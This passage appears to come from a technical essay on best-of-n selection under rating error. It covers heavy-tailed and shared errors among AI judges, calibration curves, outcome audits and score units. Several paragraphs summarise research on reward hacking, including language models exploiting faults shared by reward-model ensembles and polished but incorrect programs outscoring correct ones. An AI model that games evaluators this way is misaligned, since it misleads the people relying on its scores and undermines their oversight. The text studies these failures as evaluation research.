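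Luo's own method uses pairs of ratings that disagree by a very large amount d. If the error density falls like e^(−x⁴/4), the two errors are almost certainly close to −d/2 and d/2, so the midpoint of the ratings is close to the true value. This requires errors with thinner tails than the normal distribution. Under normal errors, the higher rating's error keeps half its original variance however large d is. Under power-law errors, a large disagreement usually comes from one very large error, which puts the midpoint far from the true value. The method therefore fails when errors are heavy-tailed, which is the case that matters most to an evaluator who fears overrated outputs.

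Estimators based on Kotlarski's identity do not need symmetric errors. Li and Vuong published the first in 1998, but their proof assumed bounded values and errors, which excludes power laws. Kurisu and Otsu (2021), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Deconvolution Estimators from Repeated Measurements*, removed that restriction and proved faster convergence under weaker conditions on the moments. Kato, Sasaki and Ura (2021) used the identity to construct confidence bands for the density of V. These bands show which overall shapes the data allow, but they show little about the upper tail, where every plausible density is close to zero. The scatter plot and the tail-dependence coefficient describe the upper tail directly.

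### Errors that all raters share

The main objection to this view is that different raters can make the same mistake. Suppose a proposal describes an impressive preliminary result that is wrong, and checking it would take a week. Every rater who reads the proposal without checking will overrate it. Let B be this shared error, so that

U₁ = V + B + X₁ and U₂ = V + B + X₂.

The formulas above still apply, but with V + B in place of V. Repeated rating removes the errors X₁ and X₂ but leaves the sum of true value V and shared error B. A persuasive output therefore looks valuable, because every rater gives it a high score.

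*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that rating the same outputs again does not separate value from error, using an argument much like the exchange argument. Adding any function h of the outputs with an average of zero to the true values, and subtracting it from every rater's error, changes the true values but leaves all the scores and all the disagreements between raters the same. No analysis of the scores can therefore show which version is correct without outside evidence or further assumptions.

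In the 80 percent example, suppose V is standard normal and B has the power-law tail that V had before. The second scores still form two groups, and χ is still 0.8. But outputs in the high group are worth no more on average than outputs chosen at random. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that hard selection works well.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much error remains in the average of J raters' scores. If B, V and the individual errors are independent, the variance of the average error is Var(B) + Var(X)/J. If Var(B) is 1 and Var(X) is 4, the error variance is 5 with one rater, 1.4 with ten, and 1.04 with a hundred. The expected disagreement between raters depends only on Var(X), so raters who agree closely may all be wrong by a large amount.

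A shared error doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every output. After the research ideas from the first section were executed, reviewers lowered their average score for the AI-written ideas from 6.0 to 4.1 but left their average for the human ideas at 4.8. Independent errors would mostly cancel in an average over 24 ideas, so the fall suggests that reviewers tended to overrate the AI ideas as a group. This would matter when comparing AI ideas with human ones, but it would distort a selection among AI ideas only to the extent that reviewers overrated some of them more than others.

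Developers have observed shared errors of the second kind in reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examines five faults that language models exploited while training against groups of reward models. The groups prevented none of them, because every member scored the faulty outputs as better. In one case, the share of outputs with the fault rose to about 50 percent for three individual reward models and for the group.

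### How often AI judges are wrong together

Recent studies measure shared error by the effective number of judges. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of their average error equals that of

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the evaluator adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. For each item, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of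 the time, whereas independence would imply 99.99 percent.

Shared difficulty explains only part of this. Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then simulated judges that had the same error rates in each group as the real ones but voted independently. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the real judges. Differences in difficulty between the groups accounted for about 7 percent of that gap, or 14 percent when the items were divided into ten groups.

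This study took the majority label of its 100 annotators as the correct answer, so an error that most people make would count as correct. The results show that AI judges depart from human opinion together, but they can't show how often humans and AI judges are wrong together. Errors shared by humans and AI judges are the greater danger when an output is persuasive.

Larger panels of LLM judges add little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges gave only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on three similar tasks. Measured by how closely their votes matched the full spread of human labels, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators, and adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise this by only 4 to 6 percent.

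More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose between pairs of answers with known preferences. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that accuracy and correlation, if one of these judges is wrong about a pair, another has about a 60 percent chance of being wrong too.

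Average correlations may also understate shared error in extreme cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, but Gaussian models calibrated to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 percent. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models fail together. The observed rate comes from only 17 problems, with a 95 percent interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

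These studies count right and wrong answers, but an evaluator who selects the best of 1,000 proposals needs to know how far several raters overrate the same output, and how often they do so by a very large amount. Judges can share most of their small errors but few of their large ones, or the reverse, so an effective number of 2 doesn't determine the tail of B.

### Raters of different kinds

Supporters of repeated rating can reply that the second rater may differ from the first. Kotlarski's identity recovers whatever the two ratings have in common. If language models overrate confident prose but a certain kind of expert does not, having the expert give the second rating moves that error from B into X₁, where the test can detect it.

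Some evidence supports this reply. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two members of a five- or seven-judge panel could make its errors 25 to 56 percent more diverse, by their measure, while slightly raising its accuracy. The replacements were individually weaker judges than the strong models they replaced, but those models had duplicated each other's errors.

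The correlation of 0.07 is low partly because the small models are inaccurate. They were wrong on about 34 percent of pairs, while the leading models were wrong on about 11 percent. With those error rates, the correlation couldn't exceed about 0.49 even if a small model failed every time a leading one did. At 0.07, a small model is wrong on about 43 percent of the pairs that a leading model gets wrong. It is right on more of those pairs than a second leading model would be, but it also disagrees with about a third of the leading model's correct choices. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies.

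Human annotators' errors may be more independent than those of AI judges. In Kohli's study, human annotators had effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI judges. But the human figures are probably too high, because the annotators' own majority defined the correct answers, so a mistake that most of them shared did not count as an error.

With more than two kinds of rater, the evaluator could try to estimate persuasiveness separately. *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (2025) proves that three sets of measurements can identify the distributions of several independent hidden factors if the measurements combine the factors in sufficiently different ways. This could apply if value and persuasiveness were independent and experts, ordinary readers and AI judges weighted them differently. The evaluator would still need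 outside knowledge to decide which factor is value.

When a different kind of rater scores the top outputs again, a drop in scores is stronger evidence of error than continued high scores are of value. If the scores fall to the average, the first rater probably overrated the outputs, provided the second rater can recognise an exceptional one. If the scores stay high, the outputs may be valuable, or they may have a fault that both kinds of rater miss.

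Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two outside measures of quality, A₁ and A₂. Suppose each equals V plus an error, with errors independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The covariance between U − A₁ and U − A₂ is then the full variance of the judge's error, including the shared part B. They consider the correction most credible when the two measures work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate AI judge.

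This proved hard in their tests. Five judges chose among 32 answers that a very small language model had written to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37 percent of the problems, but the judges' average score selected a correct one for only 10 percent. Averaging all five judges was 2.8 percentage points better than using one. With 80 pairs of answers, the two-measure correction gave no useful limit on the error for such problems, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

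They also compared two AI judges from different model families as outside measures of quality. The judges' rank correlation was 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The evaluator could check both judges against the correct answers on the maths problems. At least one judge was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, but the evaluator could not tell which from their scores.

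## The view that only real outcomes can settle it

An evaluator could catch the judges' mistakes on maths problems because somebody knew the right answers. On a stricter view, checks of this kind are the only way to find out whether high scores come from value or from error. In an outcome audit, the evaluator runs the programs, checks the proofs or carries out the proposals for a chosen subset of outputs, then compares the results with the scores. The exchange argument does not apply to this evidence, because swapping the distributions of value and error changes the outcomes but not the scores. An audit also detects errors that raters share, because whether a program passes its tests does not depend on how many raters liked it.

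### The calibration curve

*Whether or Where?*, by Gui and colleagues, is the most developed version of this approach. It uses ranks instead of raw scores. Let u be the fraction of a model's outputs that score lower than a given output, so u = 0.99 marks the start of the top 1 percent. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true value of outputs at quantile u.

The highest of n scores lies below quantile u only if all n scores do, which has probability u^n. The density of the winner's quantile is the derivative of this, n · u^(n−1). Averaging Q over that density gives

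average true value of the selected output = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

The formula uses only the ranking of the scores, so relabelling the rating scale or taking logarithms does not change its result, though either can greatly change a Hill estimate. A single pool of checked outputs is also enough to estimate the result of best-of-n selection for every n up to the size of the pool.

Suppose 40 percent of outputs in the lower half of a reward model's ranking are correct, 70 percent of those between the 50th and 99th percentiles, and only 20 percent of those in the top 1 percent. An output picked at random is correct 54.5 percent of the time. Best-of-n selection raises this to about 67 percent at n = 5, but lowers it to 46 percent at n = 64 and 22 percent at n = 300. The misranking in the top 1 percent would barely change the reward model's average accuracy because it affects only one output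 in a hundred.

Gui and colleagues summarise the top of the curve by its tail excess, the average true value above some quantile τ minus the average for all outputs:

tail excess = [1 / (1 − τ)] · ∫ (Q(u) − E[V]) du, from u = τ to u = 1.

A negative tail excess means the top-scoring outputs are worse than random ones. The tail excess depends on how wide a band of top-scoring outputs the evaluator chooses. In the example, it is −34.5 percentage points for the top 1 percent but +11.5 points for the top eighth. Best-of-n selection draws mostly from about the top 1/n of outputs, so the top eighth is informative about n = 8 but could be badly misleading about n = 100.

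The calibration curve Q also limits how the average can change as n grows. An additional output changes the result only if it beats the current best, and the change is then the difference in Q between their two quantiles. Gui and colleagues prove that the average therefore changes direction no more often than Q does. If Q rises and then falls, the evaluator can stop at the first n where another output doesn't help.

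Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues used the same quantile approach earlier, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). As stated, their theorem implies that for any bounded true value, the average changes direction at most once as n grows. That seems too strong, because if the top 1 in 10,000 outputs in the example were 90 percent correct, the average would rise, fall, and then rise again to about 90 percent at n = 100,000.

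### Three kinds of error when value is bounded

As the first section explained, when value is bounded and errors are independent, the tail of X determines the limit of best-of-n selection. That limit is the height of the calibration curve at the very top of the ranking. To see where it comes from, suppose V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let f be the density of X. An answer with score s is either correct with an error of s − 1, or incorrect with an error of s. By Bayes' rule,

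odds that it is correct = prior odds · f(s − 1) / f(s).

A high score s is therefore good evidence only if an error of s is much rarer than an error of s − 1. With standard normal error, an error of s − 1 is e^(s − 1/2) times as likely as an error of s, and this ratio grows without limit as s rises. With Laplace error of scale 1, the ratio is e at every score above 1. With power-law error and α = 2, it is (s / (s − 1))³, which tends to 1. If half of all answers are correct, these ratios give the following probabilities that an answer with a given score is correct.

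| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

The Laplace and power-law errors are hard to tell apart at a score of 4, but at a score of 100, an evaluator with power-law errors would do about as well by picking an answer at random.

Gui and colleagues extend this to any bounded true value. Let λ be the limit of −(d/dt) ln f(t) as t grows, which measures how fast the error's density falls in proportion to its size. The calibration curve then ends at

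E[V · e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

an average that gives more weight to higher values when λ is larger. Normal error has an infinite λ, and the average becomes the best possible value. Laplace error with scale b has λ = 1/b, which produces a plateau. Power-law and log-normal errors have λ = 0, so every value keeps its original weight and selection returns to the plain average.

The speed of the return depends on the tail index α, because the advantage over random choice eventually shrinks like n^(−1/α). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for α = 2.5 but 0.81 for α = 30. For Student-t errors and answers that are correct half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 when α = 1, 11 when α = 3, and between 22 and 24 when α = 5. These figures hold whether the noise scale equals the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer or is three times as large, although more noise reduces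 the benefit of selection.

### Measuring the error on known-bad outputs

An evaluator can observe the error directly in a set of outputs that share a known value. If every output is worthless, then V = 0 and each score equals its error. The evaluator can then apply the Hill estimator and peaks over threshold to the errors without deconvolution.

Gui and colleagues recommend a log-survival plot of the scores of incorrect answers, which plots the logarithm of the share scoring above t against t. An exponential tail gives a straight line with slope −λ, a normal tail gives a curve that gets steadily steeper, and a power law gives one that flattens out. For a standard normal error, the share falls by a factor of 17 between t = 2 and t = 3, and by a factor of 43 between t = 3 and t = 4. For an exponential error with scale 1, both factors are 2.7. For a power law with α = 2, they are 2.3 and 1.8.

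Unlike the calibration curve, this plot uses the scores' own units, so taking logarithms of the scores can turn a power law into a straight line. The odds formula still holds after taking logarithms if the evaluator compares the densities of correct and incorrect answers directly, without assuming that error is additive. The plot also needs many incorrect answers with high scores. Gui and colleagues did not use it on their broadest collection of real data, which had only 32 answers per prompt.

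An evaluator could plant known-bad research proposals by inserting a fatal flaw into otherwise plausible ones. This takes little work because nobody has to carry out a proposal to learn that it fails. But the evaluator can plant only the flaws they think of, which may not include the errors that matter most.

### Where selection failed in tests

In the simulations mentioned earlier, Gui and colleagues tested 162 settings by combining nine kinds of error, six correlations between score and true value (from 0.5 to 0.95), and three distributions of true value. For each setting, they generated 20,000 sets of 512 outputs. They counted a fall in true value only if a 95 percent interval for the drop excluded zero, after allowing for the search over many values of n. True value fell in 24 of the 54 settings where it was uniformly distributed. All 24 had Student-t errors, and it never fell under normal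 or Laplace error.

A more accurate evaluator delayed the fall in true value but didn't prevent it. For a tail index of 2.5, true value peaked at n = 12 when the correlation was 0.5, then fell by 0.50 standard deviations by n = 512. When the correlation was 0.95, it peaked at n = 32 and fell by 0.30. The simulations used errors that fit the theory, so they mainly show that the limits can matter at values of n that people use. They didn't test whether real reward models make such errors.

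Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from 2024, to generate 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer, once with the question and once without it. With the question, none showed a statistically supported fall in accuracy. The one clear failure was Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 without the question. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256, with a 95 percent interval from 3.2 to 8.8. The tail excess for the top 1 percent was +5.4 points with the question and −3.1 without it.

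Tulu's failure may have come more from the change of format than from the missing question. Tulu failed when Gui and colleagues removed the question and presented the answer as if the user had written it. When they kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the failure disappeared, so removing the question was not enough to cause it.

The way correctness was scored could also have contributed. The checking program extracted the final answer from a marked box and tested for an exact match. In the failing condition, Tulu's top 1 percent of answers were 2.6 percentage points less likely than the others to contain a box, a difference nearly as large as the negative tail excess. Some answers marked wrong may have been correct but in the wrong format.

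The broader test used PPE, a public benchmark for reward models. It contains 32 answers per prompt from four language models, on five tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following. Testing thirteen reward models on each task gave 65 pairs of model and task. Gui and colleagues defined the tail excess here as the accuracy of the top four answers minus the accuracy of all 32. It was negative for six pairs, all on the programming task, MBPP+.

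Some of these failures were severe. With InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scored of 32 programs gave 17.1 percentage points fewer correct programs than picking at random, and with Starling-7B it gave 16.5 points fewer. Gui and colleagues list the same version of Starling-7B that Kwa and colleagues had tested on text from a chat model, where its scores were approximately normal. The two results don't conflict, because the texts were different, but light-tailed scores on the chat model's text didn't prevent failure on code. Starling's errors on code also depended on value from the start, since it ranked a correct program above an incorrect one only 39 percent of the time.

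The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked well made. They were about 13 percent longer than other incorrect programs, and they were more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include documentation. They were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or tests. These are only correlations, but they fit the worry that polished programs earn high scores even when they are incorrect.

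The problem also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five failing reward models showed similar reversals. An audit of one model's outputs may therefore be of little use for judging another model's, even with the same evaluator and task.

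To test whether an audit can improve selection, Gui and colleagues divided the prompts for each pair into two halves. If the tail excess in one half was negative, they capped n in the other half at the value that had worked best in the first. Otherwise they kept n = 32. The cap raised accuracy by 0.85 points across all 65 pairs, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.68, and by 9.2 points across the six failing pairs. A softer rule that picked high-ranked answers with higher probability, tuned on the same checked answers, did almost as well.

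Given one half where the cap clearly helped and another where it didn't, the tail excess identified the riskier half 98 percent of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97 percent of the time, and these data don't show which is better. A measure of how far the top scores spread, which needs no checked answers, was right 36 percent of the time, worse than guessing. The advantage came from knowing which answers were correct. Focusing on the top of the ranking added little that these data could detect.

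### What a pool of checked outputs leaves open

Even perfect checks on a pool of outputs establish nothing about selection from a much larger pool. Suppose two calibration curves are identical except in the top fraction δ of outputs. The selected output comes from that region with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^n. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible true values, the average results of best-of-n selection under the two curves therefore differ by at most

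R · (1 − (1 − δ)^n) ≤ R · n · δ.

Gui and colleagues call this the invisible-tail lemma. If one output in 100,000 exploits a fault in the evaluator and receives the top score, it can change the average result by at most 1 percent of the range at n = 1,000. At n = 1,000,000, such an output is almost certainly selected.

It follows that for any pool size, another calibration curve would produce nearly the same results up to that size and declining results beyond it. Heavy-tailed errors can have this effect even if they are extremely rare. If an evaluator makes independent normal errors on all but one output in a million, and power-law errors on that one, the expected true value of the selected output eventually falls back to the average as the pool grows, and making the power-law errors rarer only delays this.

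This matters much less to an evaluator who never exceeds the n they have tested than to a developer who trains a model against reward-model scores. The same is true of the rare faults that a sample of those scores can miss.

### When no program can check the output

All of these tests used outputs that a program could mark as right or wrong. The closest equivalent for research proposals is the study in which Si and colleagues had researchers execute ideas. Each researcher had three months, and 43 of the 66 who joined finished. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know whether a person or an AI had proposed each idea, wrote 181 reviews of the resulting papers and code. Scores before and after execution were weakly correlated, as follows:

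| Score | AI ideas (24) | Human ideas (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

At face value, these figures suggest that picking the highest-rated ideas would have gained almost nothing, but they are imprecise. With 24 ideas, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54. Random disagreement among reviewers also pushes the correlation towards zero, even when both sets of scores are related to true value.

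The reviewers' comments help explain why the scores changed. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated the idea accordingly. Afterwards, nearly all of them considered the results, and many noticed weaknesses that reviewers of the written ideas had missed, such as missing baselines or heavy computing requirements. The researchers changed about three experimental details per idea but kept the proposed methods. For six AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which could have made the ideas look worse. Excluding those six did not change the main result, so the scores probably fell mostly because reviewers had overrated the written ideas, not because execution weakened them.

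The study gives much less information about the upper tail. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, which was the right way to compare AI ideas with human ones. But the top tenth of 24 ideas contains only two or three, too few to estimate the upper end of a calibration curve. The ideas were also all about ways of prompting language models, a field where 100 hours is enough for a fair test.

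Even this limited test cost about $2,900 per idea, before computing costs. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review. They suggested that AI agents might eventually execute ideas more cheaply, or that developers could train models to predict the results. But a predictive model would also make rating errors, so it would need its own audit.

### Patents and the wait for outcomes

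Economists have faced a similar problem in measuring the value of inventions. Most patents earn little and a few earn enormous sums, but the payoff can take many years to appear. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2007) estimated the upper tails of several measures of patent value. They applied the Hill estimator to citations of patents from the European and US patent offices, and to a small set of licence revenues at Harvard University. For surveys in which Dutch and British patent holders valued their own inventions, they used a maximum-likelihood method suited to grouped answers.

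The tail index was about 3 to 5 for citations but only about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns. This difference matters for selection because the level that one invention in 1,000 exceeds is about 5.6 times the minimum for a power law with α = 4, but about 5,600 times for α = 0.8. In the lower range, the variance, and possibly the mean, could be infinite.

Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, surveyed the holders of 964 inventions whose German patents had run to full term in 1995, and found that more valuable inventions received more citations. But citations, like a reward model's scores, can rank inventions well and still have a different tail index from value. If financial value were exactly the fifth power of citations, an index of 4 for citations would become 0.8 for value. We could then use citations to choose which invention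 to keep, but not to decide how much to spend on looking for more.

Data on later outcomes didn't settle the shape of the tail either. In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997) asked the holders of full-term German patents applied for in 1977 what their inventions were worth, and found that a log-normal distribution fitted the high values better than a power law. Silverberg and Verspagen agreed that the distributions looked log-normal overall, but argued that their tails were heavier than a log-normal's. The dispute resembles the one over city sizes, but is harder to settle because many of the values are the owners' own estimates.

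So an outcome measure is often another score with its own error. Owners may overrate their inventions, reviewers may misjudge an executed project, and a test suite may miss a bug. Waiting longer can improve the measure, but patents from 1977 that expired in 1995 took 18 years to do so. An evaluator of AI outputs who waited that long would learn about models that nobody used any more. In practice, evaluators have to choose an earlier outcome, such as whether an experiment worked, and accept that it covers only part of the value.

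### Auditing 30 outputs

Suppose an evaluator executes 30 top-scoring proposals and 24 of them hold up, meaning that each saves at least as many hours as a target set in advance. The observed share is p = 0.8. With m = 30 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval, a standard 95 percent interval for a proportion, is

[p + z²/(2m) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m),

which runs from about 63 to 90 percent. Most top-scoring proposals are therefore sound by this criterion, provided that the outcome measure is reliable.

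This doesn't yet show that selection helped, because ordinary proposals might do equally well. If the evaluator also executes 30 randomly chosen proposals and 15 hold up, the estimated tail excess is 30 percentage points, with an approximate interval from 7 to 53. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, executing all 60 proposals would cost about $170,000 and take more than 6,000 hours.

A pass mark prevents one extremely valuable result from dominating the estimate, but it doesn't record how valuable the successes are. If one in 50 top-scoring proposals would save thousands of hours, an audit of 30 has about a 55 percent chance of including no such proposal. The evaluator would then underestimate the benefit of selection, even if they measured each outcome accurately.

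The choice of which proposals to execute matters as much as their number. The top 30 of 1,000 are the top 3 percent, so they mainly show what to expect from the best of about 33. To learn about the best of 1,000, the evaluator could generate 30 separate batches of 1,000, score all 30,000 proposals and execute only the winner of each batch. Scoring takes little work compared with execution, and the evaluator would still execute only 30 proposals.

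## The view that a tail index is the wrong thing to estimate

Evaluators usually assume that it is worth measuring how heavy the tails of value and error are, whether they use scores, repeated ratings or executed outcomes. Critics can object that heaviness depends on the unit of measurement, that value and error are not independent, and that a language model can write only finitely many texts. The first two objections change what an evaluator should estimate, while the third mostly changes how to state the result.

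### Heaviness depends on the unit

Evaluators who ask for a rating from 1 to 10 rarely specify how much value a point represents. If raters add one point for each tenfold increase in the hours a proposal would save, their ratings follow the logarithm of true value, V. The ratings then have an exponential tail if V follows a power law, like the log-excesses in the Hill estimator, and are normally distributed if V is log-normal. So ratings can be light-tailed even when true value has infinite variance.

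When ratings are logarithmic in the true value V, the tail index α of V affects the scale of the ratings' tail but not its shape, so a peaks-over-threshold fit to the ratings gives a shape parameter of zero for every α. Suppose ratings above a high threshold exceed it by 0.5 points on average. If a point represents a doubling of value, α is 1/(0.5 · ln 2), or about 2.9, and V has a finite variance. If a point represents a tenfold increase, α is 1/(0.5 · ln 10), or about 0.87, and even the mean of V is infinite. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to find out how raters use the scale.

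The unit also changes the error. Suppose raters judge ln V with an independent normal error X of standard deviation 0.5. In hours, the score is V · e^X and the error is V · (e^X − 1), which grows with V and has a power-law tail with the same index as V. If value and error were independent with equal indices, the very high scores would split into valuable outputs and overrated ones, as in the repeated-rating example. Here they form a single group because the error scales with value. With α = 2, an output that scores 100 hours is typically worth about 61, and one that scores 10,000 about 6,100. Selection therefore works well at every level, which could not be inferred from the two tail indices alone.

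### Capped and rounded ratings

A scale that stops at 10 removes the upper tail from the ratings. Suppose hours saved follow a power law with α = 2 and a minimum of 1, and raters report them accurately but write 10 for anything higher. Among 1,000 outputs, about ten tie for the top score. Picking one of them at random saves 20 hours on average, whereas the most valuable of the 1,000 saves about 56 on average. This is above the yardstick of 32 because rare huge values raise the average. Drawing more outputs no longer helps, because a random pick from a larger tie still averages 20 hours.

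The cap also biases the Hill estimator. With a threshold of u hours, the average estimate of 1/α is ½ · (1 − (u/10)²) instead of ½. This implies an α of 2.7 at a threshold of 5, 5.6 at 8 and 10.5 at 9. Analysts usually raise the threshold to reduce bias, but here that increases it. If the scale is accurate below the cap, they can correct the estimate by dividing the sum of the log-ratios by the number of outputs that score above the threshold but below the cap. At a threshold of 5, this changes the estimate from 0.375 to 0.375/0.75 = 0.5, the correct value. The correction still depends on the power law continuing above 10, where there are no data.

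Rounding restricts the estimate further. If raters use whole numbers and the threshold is 8, every higher rating is a 9 or a 10. The Hill estimate is then between ln(9/8) and ln(10/8), which puts the estimated α between 4.5 and 8.5, whatever the proposals are worth. Rounding changes a rating by at most half a point, so the error in points can't be heavy-tailed. But when each point represents a tenfold increase in hours, half a point is a factor of about 3.

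Analysts can also make a tail heavier, as the conversion of bounded scores in *Best-of-Tails* does.

### Scores from pairwise comparisons

Many evaluators ask people or AI judges which of two outputs is better. If the judges never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only the ranking, not the size of the gaps in quality. Any information about the gaps comes from how often judges choose the weaker output, and turning that frequency into a score requires an assumption.

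The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model for paired comparisons. It gives each output a score s such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

The link function turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one output beats the other. If the link function is logistic, the difference is the logarithm of the odds that one output beats the other. An analyst who used the cumulative normal distribution instead would assign different scores to the same win rates. In the table, B is a fixed reference output with a score of 0.

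| Win rate against B | Odds | Log-odds (Bradley-Terry score) | Score with a normal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 9.2 | 3.7 |

The same win rates can produce three different classes of tail, depending on the scale used to express them. If the log-odds of winning have an exponential tail, the odds have a power-law tail and the scores from a normal link have a roughly normal tail.

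In principle, comparisons among several outputs can test the link function. If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 98.8 percent of the time, while the normal link predicts 99.5 percent. But telling these two predictions apart reliably would take about 1,500 comparisons of A with C.

The scores of the best outputs are the most arbitrary. An output that wins all 20 of its comparisons has an infinite maximum-likelihood score, so analysts apply smoothing. Adding half a win and half a loss against a reference output gives a score of 3.7, while adding one of each gives 3.0.

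Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the resulting scores are measured in log-odds of being preferred. An output can win 99 percent of its comparisons because it is much more valuable, or because it is slightly better in a way that everyone notices. The tail of these scores therefore reflects how clear people's preferences are.

### Fixing the unit or using ranks

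An evaluator can respond by choosing a unit, such as hours saved, and asking raters to estimate in it. The choice of unit matters even for a simple average. Suppose one rater estimates that proposal A would save 1 hour and another estimates 100, while both estimate 20 hours for proposal B. Proposal A ranks higher if the evaluator averages the hours, but lower if they average the logarithms of the hours.

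The unit matters more when a developer trains a model on the score. Kwa and colleagues point out that a developer can sometimes rescale a heavy-tailed reward to make it light-tailed, which avoids catastrophic Goodhart. For example, researchers who train systems on Atari games often limit each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1. But if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, rescaling can create a new problem. A stock-trading system whose rewards have upper and lower limits has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond those limits, however enormous they are.

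An evaluator can instead use only the ranking of the scores and compare it with outcomes, as the calibration curve does. The result no longer depends on the unit of the score, but it still depends on the unit of true value. Suppose every ordinary proposal saves 10 hours, while 90 percent of the top-scoring ones save 1 hour and the rest save 1,000. The top group averages about 101 hours, so selecting by score looks worthwhile. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the top group averages 0.3 and ordinary proposals average 1, so selection looks harmful. Someone who wants the largest total saving should use hours, while someone who needs a single dependable proposal may prefer the logarithm.

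This choice doesn't affect whether higher scores are better if the error is independent of V and its density is log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, as with normal and Laplace errors. Gui and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a higher score never lowers the average of any quantity that increases with V, whether hours or their logarithm. They also prove that for every smooth error density that is not log-concave, there is a two-valued V for which a higher score sometimes means a lower average V. Power-law error densities are never log-concave. Log-concavity is more directly relevant to selection than a tail index, but the result still requires a scale on which the error is additive and independent of value.

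### When error depends on value

Independence between value and rating error is a strong assumption, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a reason to doubt it. More complicated plans are likely to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, so their value and their rating errors should both vary more. The post also notes that some very good plans may be easier to evaluate than others, because a computer can check a formal proof efficiently.

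Dependence can make selection harmful, which is hard to do without it. *Constructing Goodhart*, another forum post, looks for a model in which optimising an almost-correct measure is worse than not optimising at all. It starts with a measure that is the true objective plus a random function, but optimising that measure more still helps on average under a wide variety of assumptions.

In the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues described earlier, V is standard normal and the evaluator makes errors, with variance 4, only on outputs with V between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of true value, and the evaluator scores the best outputs perfectly because they fall outside that range. The table compares the average true value of outputs scoring above t in this case with the average when every output has an independent error of variance 4.

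| Threshold t | Share above t, dependent error | Average value, dependent error | Average value, independent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 | 0.98 |
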